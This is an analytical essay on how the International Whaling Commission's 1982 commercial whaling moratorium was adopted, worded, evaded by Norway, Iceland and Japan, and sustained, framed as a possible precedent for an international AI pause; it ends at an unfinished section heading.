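# The 1982 whaling moratorium as a precedent for pausing AI

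## How commercial whaling came to be banned, and what the 1982 decision says

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body of governments that regulates whaling, adopted a moratorium that sets the commercial catch limit for every stock of whales at zero. The moratorium has applied since the 1985/86 season, and the latest push to reopen commercial whaling failed at the IWC's 2026 meeting (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). It can be compared to an AI pause, meaning a halt, agreed or imposed, on developing AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. In both cases governments would have to give up an activity that earns money and that any one of them could carry on alone. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson 2016) examined whaling and eleven other past moratoria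 for lessons about climate engineering, another disputed technology.

### The treaty and its voting rules

Fifteen governments signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington in December 1946. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told Mongabay (2026) that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) began as a "whaler's club". The convention's preamble supports her description, because it presents conserving whale stocks as a way to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Members have disagreed ever since over whether conservation or the industry should take priority.

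The drafters put the working rules (seasons, minimum sizes, catch limits) into an annex, the Schedule, so that the IWC could change them without a new round of ratification. Each member has one vote. A simple majority decides ordinary business, but a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the members voting. The change must also be based on "scientific findings" and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and of people who buy whale products. The findings come from a Scientific Committee, which estimates the size of stocks and recommends limits. In 1982 a second body, the Technical Committee, first voted on each proposal by simple majority before the full meeting, or plenary, decided.

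A government can object to an amendment within 90 days of being notified of it. One objection delays the amendment for all members by another 90 days, during which other governments may also object. The amendment then binds every member except the objectors, who stay exempt until they withdraw their objections. A large majority can therefore change the rules, but only for members that don't object. A member can also leave the Convention on 30 June of any year by giving notice by 1 January. The Convention leaves enforcement to each government, which prosecutes its own whalers and appoints and pays the inspectors on its own factory ships, the vessels that process whales at sea.

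### Why the quotas failed

The first Schedule capped the Antarctic catch of the factory fleets at 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, and the fleets could fill the limit with any mix of these species. The unit made some sense as a way of counting whale oil, but it was hopeless for conservation because it didn't reflect how many of each species were left. A crew that came across one of the last blue whales in an area had every reason to shoot it, since a single kill filled a whole unit.

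The treaty made matters worse by forbidding the IWC to limit the number of factory ships or to divide the catch among them. All the fleets shared one catch limit, and the season closed for everyone when they reached it, which rewarded the fleets that killed fastest. The IWC tried to lower catches and shorten seasons, but according to Hovden, in *International Whaling* (2023), disputes and delays in the negotiations kept the cuts small and gradual, and stocks kept falling.

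Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The IWC responded by protecting species one at a time, generally after whaling had already depleted them. The Environmental Investigation Agency dates the worldwide ban on hunting blue and humpback whales to 1966 and the ban on hunting fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere to 1976. By then the industry was shrinking because too few whales were left, and some national fleets had stopped whaling before there was a general ban.

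### From Stockholm to a majority

In 1972 the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to all commercial whaling. Proposals for a halt failed in the IWC in 1972, 1973 and 1974. In 1974 the members adopted the New Management Procedure as a compromise. It replaced pooled limits with a separate limit for each stock.

The procedure was based on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year, and on the stock size that produces it. A stock more than 20 per cent above that size was an "initial management stock", and one close to it was a "sustained management stock". Whalers could generally take up to 90 per cent of the maximum sustainable yield from either class. For every 1 per cent that a stock was below the target size, its catch limit fell by a tenth of the full limit. At 4 per cent below, the limit was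 54 per cent of the yield (0.9 × 0.6), and at 10 per cent below it was zero. Stocks below that level were "protection stocks", closed to commercial whaling.

This rule is sensible in principle, but it needs two numbers for each stock, and for many stocks nobody had reliable ones. The best account of what went wrong, and of the 1982 meeting generally, is a report by congressional staff printed in the US House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). Most of the Scientific Committee had concluded that earlier estimates of the Bryde's whale stock off Peru were two to six times too high and that only about 1,000 animals remained. Japan based one set of sperm whale estimates on data that other scientists could not check. The staff openly sided with the conservationists, but their examples are specific and explain why some uncommitted governments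 came to prefer a general halt over another round of stock-by-stock bargaining.

Those governments still needed three-quarters of the vote. Through the 1970s the IWC had around 20 members, of which eight to ten followed Japan's lead. If all 20 voted, six votes against could block a proposal. Then, between 1980 and 1982, 18 countries joined, most of them sympathetic to the conservationists. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* counts the 1982 moratorium among the measures that new members made possible. The change in membership affected the vote more than any new discovery about whales did.

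### The vote of July 1982

Five proposals to end or suspend commercial whaling were on the agenda when the IWC met in Brighton, England, in July 1982. The leading conservationist governments agreed beforehand to unite behind the mildest, a proposal from Seychelles that would delay the halt by three years. They did so because several friendly states, including the Netherlands, feared that the whaling nations would otherwise quit the IWC and leave it with nothing to regulate.

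The conservationists also used catch limits as leverage. In the Technical Committee they voted through very low limits for the coming year, cutting the one for Southern Hemisphere minke whales from 8,102 to 2,467. In the plenary they offered to let the whaling countries raise these limits again if the delayed halt passed. The minke limit ended at 7,072, and the bargain raised the limits across all stocks by about 6,000 whales. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs recorded that the conservationists never secured a promise from the whaling countries not to lodge objections.

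The bargain is also a small example of how limits came to exceed scientific advice. The Scientific Committee had suggested a catch of between 78 and 103 fin whales a year off Spain, and the plenary allowed 120. Most of the committee's scientists had advised a limit of zero for the Peruvian stock, but the plenary allowed 165. The members agreed to these figures the day after they voted to end commercial whaling.

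The moratorium passed on 23 July by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against it. Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained, and two of the 39 members did not attend. Eight countries had whaling industries at the time, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, and Spain was the only one to vote yes.

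The proposal to halt commercial whaling needed three-quarters of the members voting, not counting abstentions. Thirty-two governments voted, so it needed 24 votes, and it received 25. The IWC applied the rule the same way the next day, when it passed the Peruvian limit by 12 votes to 3, exactly three-quarters, with 17 abstentions. If the rule had counted all 37 delegations present, the halt would have failed with 68 per cent.

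The rule requires at least three yes votes for every no vote. Seven noes required 21 yeses, so four supporters could have abstained and the proposal would still have passed. But if two of the five abstainers had voted no, the result would have been 25 to 9, or 73.5 per cent in favour, and the proposal would have failed. The staff report calls the margin comfortable, which seems to overstate it.

The proposal also nearly failed over a side issue. Several Latin American governments held that the IWC had no authority inside a country's 200-mile coastal zone and wanted the proposal to say so. During a fifteen-minute break before the vote, Mexico, Uruguay and Peru tried and failed to agree on wording. Staff of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs thought that a deal would have either lost the proposal its majority or removed coastal whaling from it.

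Opponents' main argument was that a moratorium lacked the legal basis the Convention requires. Norway and Japan pointed out that amendments must rest on science and that the Scientific Committee had not recommended a general halt. Switzerland abstained partly for that reason. The argument has merit, because some minke stocks numbered in the hundreds of thousands and even the Seychelles delegation accepted that the southern minke whale was in no danger of extinction. Supporters replied that whaling nations were partly to blame for the missing science, because they had withheld or falsified data, and that the prudent course was to stop. The dispute was decided by vote because the Convention gives no court or committee the job of resolving it.

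### Paragraph 10(e), clause by clause

The two-sentence decision became paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, and its wording is unchanged in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018).

The 1982 decision opens with "Notwithstanding the other provisions of paragraph 10". Those provisions set out the stock classes of the New Management Procedure, which the members left in place but overrode. For example, the fin whales off East Greenland and Iceland are still listed as a sustained management stock, a class for which paragraph 10 permits commercial whaling. Their catch limit was 167 in 1983 and is now zero.

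The operative rule then sets "catch limits for the killing for commercial purposes of whales from all stocks" at zero. The words "moratorium", "ban" and "prohibited" do not appear. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes the Seychelles delegate, who insisted that the text was "a catch limit proposal not a ban or a moratorium". This softer-sounding wording probably helped persuade hesitant governments to vote yes. Conservationists also wanted a zero limit because it would be hard to reverse. It applies to each stock separately, so a government that wanted to resume whaling would need three-quarters of the votes for every stock. The same voting rule, which had let a minority of whaling states block a halt through the 1970s, would now let a minority of their opponents block its repeal.

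The zero catch limit applies to "the 1986 coastal and the 1985/86 pelagic seasons and thereafter". Pelagic whaling is whaling by factory fleets on the open sea. Seychelles chose these dates because most of the multi-year quotas already granted would have run out by then and the industry would have had time to wind down. Governments had to decide much sooner whether to object. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1982), a circular of 6 August, gave them until 4 November 1982. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. For the other governments, the paragraph came into force on 3 February 1983, nearly three years before the first seasons it covered.

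People still argue about the second sentence. It requires the IWC to keep the provision under review, based on "the best scientific advice", and to assess comprehensively "by 1990 at the latest" how the zero limits have affected the stocks. The IWC must then "consider modification of this provision" and the setting of different limits. Morishita, a Japanese government scientist who favours whaling, reads this as a temporary suspension that was meant to end in new limits above zero. He is right that nothing in the text makes the halt permanent. In the years before the vote, British and Swedish delegates had also spoken of resuming whaling if the evidence allowed it.

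His reading goes further than the text, though. The text obliges the IWC only to assess and to consider, so the IWC can comply by considering a change and then declining to make it. The zero catch limit also stays in force if the review comes late or ends in disagreement. The Netherlands had proposed in Brighton to limit the halt to ten years, but withdrew the amendment before the vote. Because the halt had no expiry date, the whalers could not simply wait for it to end. They needed a new three-quarters majority to lift it, which they have never had.

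The zero catch limit covers only killing "for commercial purposes", so indigenous communities can still hunt whales for their own food under separate limits in paragraph 13. The 2018 Schedule allows these communities to land a total of up to 392 bowhead whales from the seas around the Bering Strait from 2019 through 2025. The members had set up the framework for these hunts at the same Brighton meeting, largely at the urging of the United States, whose Alaskan whalers depended on it. Japan's delegate pointed out that there were fewer than 4,000 bowheads but hundreds of thousands of minke whales, and asked why other stocks could not recover while being hunted if bowheads could.

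The moratorium also does not cover scientific whaling. Article VIII of the Convention lets any government issue its nationals special permits to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit", and exempts that killing from the rest of the treaty. Because the Schedule is part of the treaty, no vote on the Schedule can restrict research whaling. Japan later relied on this article, and Norway relied on its objection.

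## How Norway, Iceland and Japan went on whaling

Governments that wanted to keep whaling after 1982 could object to the moratorium, leave the Convention and rejoin with a reservation, issue special permits for research, or leave permanently. A reservation is a statement made on joining a treaty that exempts the state from one of its rules. Norway, Iceland and Japan have each used more than one of these options. The totals below add up the entries in the IWC's catch record, *Total catches since 1986*, which runs to the 2018/19 Antarctic season and includes whales that crews shot but failed to land.

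| Legal route | Country | Period | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway | 1986–87 and 1993–2018 | 14,037 |
| Objection | Soviet Union | 1985/86–1986/87 | 6,056 |
| Objection | Japan | 1985/86–1987 | 5,519 |
| Reservation | Iceland | 2006–2018 | 1,305 |
| Special permit | Japan | 1987/88–2018/19 | 17,559 |
| Special permit | Iceland | 1986–89 and 2003–07 | 562 |
| Special permit | Norway | 1988–94 | 289 |
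| Special permit | South Korea | 1986 | 69 |

### Norway's objection

Peru, the Soviet Union, Japan and Norway objected in time. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan gave up its own in 1986 under threat of American trade sanctions. The Soviet fleet took 3,028 minke whales in each of two more Antarctic seasons and then stopped, although Russia still holds the objection. Norway is the only one of the four that still whales under its objection.

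Even Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season. For the next few years it killed small numbers of whales for research, and in 1993 it resumed the commercial hunt with a catch of 157 minke whales. It could do so because it had objected both to the moratorium and to the IWC's 1985 decision to class the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic as a protection stock, which would have closed the hunt even without the moratorium. The catch peaked at 736 in 2014.

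An objection carries no conditions, so Norway sets its own quota. It uses a version of the Revised Management Procedure, the IWC's method for calculating safe catch limits from uncertain data. IWC members agreed on the procedure in the 1990s but have never used it to reopen commercial whaling. Its "tuning level" is the size at which a stock should settle in the long run, as a percentage of the stock's unhunted size. The IWC chose 72 per cent, but Norway has gone down to 60, which allows larger catches.

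In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), other members protested that Norway had raised its quota again after three earlier calls to stop. In *Resolution 2001-5* (2001), they also complained about the less cautious tuning level. Such resolutions are only recommendations, and Norway continued whaling.

Norwegian whalers caught 418 minke whales in 2026, about a quarter of their government's quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). So neither the IWC nor the quota is limiting the catch. The more likely limits are the number of boats still whaling and the demand for the meat.

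Norway's government argues that minke whales are plentiful and that hunting them is a normal use of a marine resource, no different from fishing. Estimates of around 100,000 animals or more support the first point, and mean that the 2026 catch was less than half a per cent of the stock. The critics have a better case on openness. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, accuses Norway of dismantling its monitoring of the hunt and refusing to give the IWC data on how the whales die. It also counts more than 230 tonnes of whale products exported over 15 years, which Norway can sell abroad because it holds a separate reservation to the international ban on trade in them. Whale and Dolphin Conservation, another campaign group, objects to the killing of pregnant females, as in *More pregnant whales killed by Norway as latest hunt season ends* (Groves, 2026). That objection is more about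 cruelty than conservation, so Norway can't answer it by pointing to a healthy stock.

### Iceland's reservation

Iceland voted against the 1982 moratorium but let the deadline for objections pass, so the zero catch limit bound it from the start. Some accounts wrongly list it among the countries that objected. The IWC lists all of Iceland's catches from 1986 to 1989 (292 fin whales and 70 sei whales) as taken under special permits, not under objection.

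Iceland left the IWC in 1992. In 2001 it applied to rejoin with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), but a majority of members refused to accept the reservation that year and again at the 2002 annual meeting. Members considered the question again in October 2002, at a special meeting in Cambridge called mainly to settle the limits for bowhead whales. The IWC's *2002 Special Meeting* describes Iceland's membership as the major item of the morning. This time Iceland was admitted, by 19 votes to 18.

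In its reservation, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while IWC talks on a new management scheme were making progress. The talks stalled, and in October 2006 Icelandic whalers resumed commercial hunting. By 2018 they had killed 852 fin whales and 453 minke whales under the reservation.

The legal dispute is about whether a state that did not claim an exemption from the moratorium while it was a member can get one by rejoining. The Convention does not mention reservations. Under the general law of treaties, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and if the treaty sets up an organisation, the reservation normally needs that organisation's acceptance. Several governments thought Iceland's reservation was incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose. The Dutch government's Treaty Database records formal objections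 from Argentina, Mexico and the Netherlands in February 2003. The Netherlands called the moratorium a "fundamental and longstanding" part of the system, and Mexico declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the Convention.

Iceland has a decent argument that its reservation fits the Convention's object and purpose, since the Convention was written to allow whaling as well as to conserve whales. It is also hard to argue that the IWC never accepted the reservation, even though it did so by one vote and after two refusals. The stronger argument against the reservation is that the deadline for objections means little if a government that misses it can leave, rejoin and claim the same exemption years later. No court has ruled on the point. In practice, Iceland is a member of the IWC and sets its own quotas, and the governments that objected to its reservation have not taken the matter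 further.

Iceland's hunt has been irregular for reasons that have little to do with the moratorium. Its whalers took no fin whales in 2011, 2012, 2016 or 2017, for example, although Iceland's reservation to the moratorium applied in all four years. In December 2024 an interim government issued licences for 2025 to 2029. The quotas for 2026 were 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales, and whalers had killed 80 fin whales by September, according to figures from the campaign group Humane World for Animals cited in *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026).

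Iceland's government plans to submit a bill to parliament in February 2027 that could ban whaling, though it is still weighing its options, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The only whaling company still active there is unworried because earlier attempts at a ban have failed (The Star's *Iceland's last whaling company shrugs off threat of permanent ban* (2026)).

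### Japan's special permits

Japan gave up its objection, and the moratorium took effect for it after the 1986/87 Antarctic season, in which its fleet killed 1,941 minke whales. The next season the fleet returned to the Antarctic, this time with special permits for research under Article VIII of the Convention.

The second paragraph of Article VIII requires whalers to process the carcasses "so far as practicable" and deal with the proceeds as their government directs. Selling the meat is therefore legal, and Japan used the income to help pay for the research. The Schedule requires governments to show their plans to the IWC's Scientific Committee before issuing permits, but the committee can only comment on them.

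*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's judgment in a case Australia brought against Japan, gives the fullest account of the Antarctic hunts. The first programme, JARPA, ran from 1987/88 to 2004/05. Its plan proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Japan dropped the sperm whales, started with 300 minkes a year and later raised the number to about 400. The fleet killed more than 6,700 minkes over 18 years. A separate programme in the North Pacific began in 1994 and took minke, sei, Bryde's and sperm whales.

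Japan said it was collecting the data the IWC needed for the review promised in paragraph 10(e). This was a reasonable aim, since members had justified the moratorium partly by the lack of good data. But Australia could point to a study group that the Japanese government had commissioned, which in 1984 recommended scientific whaling "in order to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean".

The second programme, JARPA II, began in November 2005 and was much larger. Japan planned to take 850 minke whales a year, give or take 10 per cent, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan launched it before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the first programme, so 63 of the committee's participants refused to assess the new plan.

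### The 2014 judgment

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in May 2010. The main question was whether Japan had granted the JARPA II permits "for purposes of scientific research", as Article VIII requires. Japan at first argued that judges could step in only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter standard, that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

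The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". The judges found that it did involve scientific research, in a broad sense. They also accepted that researchers cannot examine a whale's organs or stomach contents without killing it, and they did not consider lethal research unreasonable in itself. They ruled against the permits because Japan could not justify the number of whales killed.

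Japan's plan roughly doubled the minke catch, but Japan had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods. It justified the larger catch by citing new aims, chiefly to model how whale species compete for food, but by its own calculations the planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give reliable results. The figure of 850 minkes depended on detecting changes within six years, rather than the twelve allowed for the other two species, and a shorter period requires a larger sample. Japan gave one reason for the six years, then withdrew it and gave another, and its own expert witness called the period "arbitrary".

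The catches then bore little relation to the plan:

| Species | Planned | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850 a year (± 10%) | 853 in the first season; about 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012/13 |
| Fin | 10 a year for two seasons, then 50 a year | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 a year from the third season | none |

Japan blamed the shortfall in its catch on a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by Sea Shepherd, whose activists harassed the fleet at sea. The judges thought sabotage could explain part of the shortfall in some seasons, but the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. Japan missed its humpback target because it had agreed to a request from the IWC's chair, and the fleet's main ship could not haul large whales aboard.

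Japan's defence of the shortfall in its catch probably hurt its case more than the shortfall did. Japan told the court that smaller catches could still produce useful science, over a longer period or with less precision. If so, it was hard to see why the programme needed 850 whales a year. And if Japan could model competition between species with no dead humpbacks and almost no dead fin whales, that modelling could not justify doubling the minke catch.

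The programme also produced little science from the roughly 3,600 minkes it killed. Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales between them and did not address the programme's aims. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic hunt was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The court did not base its decision on such remarks. It held that officials' motives, such as selling meat, providing jobs or reopening commercial whaling, do not disqualify a programme if the research alone justifies the number of whales killed.

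The court found by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had breached the moratorium in every year it issued them. It ordered Japan, by the same margin, to revoke the permits and grant no more under JARPA II. It ruled against Australia on one point, finding by 13 votes to 3 that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for review in advance.

The judges declined to define scientific research and rejected Australia's proposed definition, which would have allowed killing only where no other method worked. They did not rule on whether the first programme was legal, whether Japan's aims had scientific merit or whether whaling is good policy. They also did not decide Australia's central accusation, that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. They did not need to, because they held that the moratorium covers all whaling except genuine research under Article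 VIII and indigenous subsistence hunting. A permit that fails the research test therefore breaches the moratorium, whatever the whalers' motives.

### Japan's reply

Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then proposed a new programme there, NEWREP-A, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. An expert panel convened by the IWC said the proposal had not shown that the researchers needed to kill whales, but Japan started the programme anyway.

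The new quota was about 60 per cent lower than the old one, but the catch rose from about 200 whales a year over the last four seasons of JARPA II to between 333 and 335 every season under the new programme. Japan had fixed one of the defects that the court identified, the gap between planned and actual catches, by setting a target that the fleet could meet. The North Pacific hunt also continued, since the judgment did not cover it.

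Japan also made another lawsuit harder to bring. The case had been possible only because Australia and Japan had both accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance for most disputes. In October 2015 Japan changed its declaration to exclude disputes about research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea. This left Japan to judge for itself whether NEWREP-A was lawful, and nobody has tested the programme in court. It might have passed, because the number of whales was smaller and Japan had explained that number better.

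### Japan's withdrawal

At the IWC's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018, Japan made a last attempt to get permission to whale commercially. It proposed catch limits for abundant stocks and a change to the voting rules that would have let a simple majority adopt some amendments to the Schedule. The members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced in December that it would leave the IWC. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers set out the next day.

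Leaving the International Whaling Commission freed Japan from the moratorium, but it also removed Japan's legal cover for hunting in the Antarctic, because only members can issue special permits under Article VIII. Japan ended its Antarctic hunt, the one conservationists had fought hardest, and confined its whalers to its territorial waters and 200-mile exclusive economic zone. In the last year of research whaling, Japanese crews killed 640 whales, 334 in the Antarctic and 306 in the North Pacific. In 2023, as commercial whalers, they killed 294, less than 80 per cent of their quota.

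Japan's government gives three reasons for whaling, some stronger than others. It says that some stocks are abundant enough to hunt, and that it calculates its catch limits using the IWC's own Revised Management Procedure. This is a serious argument for minke and Bryde's whales, but a weaker one for fin whales, which Japan added to its hunt in 2024 with a limit of 59, because conservation scientists still class the species as vulnerable.

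Japan's second argument is that the IWC abandoned the purpose of its own treaty. The International Court of Justice gave this some support in its 2014 judgment, when it read the Convention as protecting whales while "allowing for their sustainable exploitation" and held that the IWC's amendments and recommendations cannot alter that purpose. But the court also applied the moratorium as valid law, and the Convention does not oblige members to vote for catch limits above zero. Opponents add that the law of the sea requires states to work through international organisations to conserve whales, and they doubt that Japan can do this from outside the IWC. Japan replies that it still attends the IWC as an observer and sends scientists to its meetings.

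Japan's last argument is that foreigners should not decide which animals its people may eat. Its coastal communities have eaten whale for centuries, but the custom has shrunk. Annual consumption fell from 233,000 tonnes in 1962 to about 2,000 in recent years, and the industry is now looking for customers. When its new factory ship, the Kangei Maru, called at the port of Hakata in August 2026, the operator said the visit was meant to encourage people in Fukuoka to eat more whale, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

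## What the moratorium achieved and why it has lasted

### Catches and recovery

By 2018 Norway, Iceland and Japan had killed 38,539 whales since the moratorium began, according to the Animal Welfare Institute (2018). In the 1960s whalers killed that many in less than seven months, on average. Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s* puts the total for that decade at 703,000, with about 80,000 killed in each of the worst years.

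| Period | Whales killed |
|---|---|
| 1960s | about 70,000 a year |
| 1970/71 | 38,771, not counting minkes |
| 1979/80 | about 15,100, of which 11,700 were minkes |
| 1986 | 6,727 |
| 1987 | 1,856 |
| 1988 | 669 |
| 2005 | 2,319 |
| 2022 | 1,390 |

The figures for the 1970s come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics* (1981), a Norwegian series that recorded the world's catch. Those from 1986 onwards are sums of the entries in the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* and include indigenous hunts. The 2005 total is the highest since 1986. Of the 1,390 whales killed in 2022, commercial whalers took 999 and indigenous hunters most of the rest.

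Some whale populations have grown a great deal. The humpbacks that migrate along Australia's east coast numbered as few as 150 in the 1960s and about 50,000 in 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Others have hardly recovered. NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, estimated in 2012 that about 30 right whales were left in the eastern North Pacific. Whaling cut the number of blue whales from about 340,000 to 5,000, and the Pacific population is still in a critical state. Yet nobody has reported catching a blue or right whale since the moratorium took effect, according to Our World in Data (2026).

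A population that small grows slowly even when nobody hunts it, and a catch limit of zero doesn't stop fishing gear and ships from killing whales. The IWC's communications manager told Mongabay that fishing gear kills more than 300,000 cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) a year. Most of these are small species that the moratorium never covered, but some are large whales.

### How much the ban caused

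The IWC had already banned humpback hunting in 1966, twenty years before the moratorium's zero limits applied, so it is doubtful how much the moratorium helped Australia's humpbacks, a popular example of its success. The same doubt applies to catches, since about four-fifths of the fall from the 1960s average to today's level had happened by 1979/80, before the vote.

Part of the explanation is economic. As whales became scarce, each one cost more to find, while cheaper substitutes replaced whale oil in soap, margarine and machinery. The number of catcher boats, which chase and harpoon the whales, fell from 184 in 1970/71 to 36 in 1979/80. *Did regulation save the whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2005) credits economics rather than the moratorium.

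Falling demand probably explains most of the decline in whaling, but the catch seems to have fallen too abruptly for that to be the only cause. In 1979 the IWC banned factory ships from hunting any whales except minkes. The catch of other large whales fell from about 10,500 to 3,420 in a single season, and the Soviet catch of them fell from more than 6,000 to 178. Then, between 1986 and 1988, the world's total catch fell by nine-tenths. Demand doesn't disappear that quickly, and Japanese and Norwegian whalers found buyers again when they resumed hunting. Regulation clearly mattered, though some of the most important rules came before the moratorium.

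Most of the hunting that the moratorium directly stopped was of minkes, which made up more than three-quarters of the catch in 1979/80. They were also the least depleted of the main species, with numbers only about 20 per cent below their level before modern whaling. Earlier bans on hunting particular species deserve most of the credit that Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency gave the moratorium when she told Mongabay that it had "literally saved the great whales from extinction".

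The moratorium's larger achievement is the hunts that never restarted, which a table of catches can't show. Under the old system of stock-by-stock limits, a population of 50,000 humpbacks would have been an obvious candidate for a new quota. Conservation groups claim in a joint statement published by OceanCare that the moratorium has saved hundreds of thousands of whales. Their baseline is an earlier catch of around 38,000 a year, which fits the early 1970s much better than the years just before the vote. But even at the lower 1979/80 rate, whalers would have killed about 600,000 whales in forty years, so the claim still holds if we assume that people would have kept buying the meat.

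### The voting rule

Lifting the zero limits takes the same three-quarters majority that imposed them. The IWC now has 89 members. If all of them vote, a change needs 67 votes, and 23 members can block it. Abstentions reduce both numbers. Japan's last attempt, a package put to a vote in 2018, needed 51 of the 68 votes cast and got 27.

Both camps have recruited members to shift this balance, and critics regularly accuse Japan of buying the votes of small states with aid. In 2016, Herzog and Parson saw signs that opponents of whaling were losing their safe majority, and noted that many observers thought the arrangement unsustainable. The arrangement has since survived Japan's departure, partly because opponents don't need a majority to keep the ban.

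The three-quarters rule frustrates conservationists too. Brazil first proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic in 1998, and the proposal has never won the majority it needs. The Queenslander reports that pro-whaling delegations have walked out of some meetings to prevent a vote. The rule favours whatever is already in the Schedule, so the conservationists' narrow win in 1982 has mattered far more than any majority they have had since.

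### American sanctions

The voting rule explains why the ban stayed in the Schedule, but not why countries that were exempt from the ban stopped whaling. Of the 6,727 whales killed in 1986, Japanese, Norwegian and Soviet crews took 6,176, legally, because their governments had objected to the ban. Two years later all three commercial hunts had ended, and pressure from the United States was a large part of the reason.

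Two acts of Congress made this pressure possible. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the commerce secretary certifies a country whose nationals "diminish the effectiveness" of an international fishery conservation programme, and the president may then ban imports of its fish. Under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979, a country certified for undermining the whaling Convention would lose at least half of its fishing allocation within 200 miles of the American coast, and the president could not waive this penalty. Japan's large fleet off Alaska caught fish worth far more than the country's whale catch.

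In November 1984 Japan promised the United States that it would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988. In return, the United States would not certify Japan for the whales it killed in the meantime, as long as it kept to agreed limits.

Conservation groups sued to stop the deal. They argued that any whaling above the IWC's limits diminished the Convention's effectiveness, so the secretary had to certify Japan. Two lower courts agreed, but in June 1986 the Supreme Court reversed them by 5 votes to 4 in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society*. The majority held that Congress had not told the secretary to certify every breach of a quota, and that he could reasonably prefer a firm promise to stop. The dissenters replied that Congress had made the penalty automatic to prevent this kind of bargaining.

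The dissenters may have had the better reading of the law, but the deal worked, at least on its own terms. Japan gave up its objection soon after the ruling. The other two objectors came under the same pressure. The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and cut its fishing allocation by half, and the Soviet fleet made its last Antarctic hunt in 1986/87. The United States certified Norway in 1986, and Norway suspended commercial whaling after the following season. Both governments had other reasons to stop, including falling profits, so it's hard to say how much the sanctions contributed, though the timing suggests they contributed a good deal.

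The threat of sanctions then lost its force. American boats took over the fishing in American waters, so when the United States certified Japan in 1988 for its research whaling, Japan had almost no fishing allocation left to cut. The remaining penalty was a ban on imports, which the law lets the president decline to impose. The United States certified Norway in 1993, Japan again in 2000 and Iceland in 2004, 2011 and 2014, but no president has banned imports over whaling. A ban would have meant a trade dispute with an ally over an industry that hardly mattered to either economy. In 2016 the American commissioner was still telling the IWC that Norwegian and Icelandic whaling diminished the commission's effectiveness, wording that had once carried a penalty, but he only urged the two countries to stop.

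### A shrinking market

Whaling returned as the American threat faded, but on a small scale, because few people want the meat. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling and picks its examples accordingly, has collected evidence from all three countries. In Norway, a feed company reportedly turned more than 113 tonnes of whale products into food for animals on fur farms in 2016, and sellers gave away more than 80 pallets of old whale meat in 2017. About 1 per cent of Icelanders eat whale regularly. In Japan, at least 3,500 supermarkets have stopped selling it. Norway's government agrees with the agency's main point and admits that fishing pays better.

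The agency also says that government subsidies keep the industry going. If so, a weak market alone won't end whaling in a country whose government is willing to pay for it on principle. But the weak market does make the moratorium easier to keep, because most governments would gain nothing from reopening the hunt and the few companies still whaling are too small to have much lobbying power. Public opinion can also turn against the industry. In Iceland, the share of people opposed to whaling rose from 18 per cent in 2013 to 51 per cent in 2023.

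The moratorium has also helped to keep the market small. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, forbids international commercial trade in the products of the great whales, in deference to the IWC. Norway, Iceland and Japan hold reservations that let them trade with one another, but that market is much smaller than a world market would be. Conservation groups fear that if the moratorium ended, CITES members would allow the trade again and new buyers would give whalers a reason to expand.

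### Why zero is easier to check

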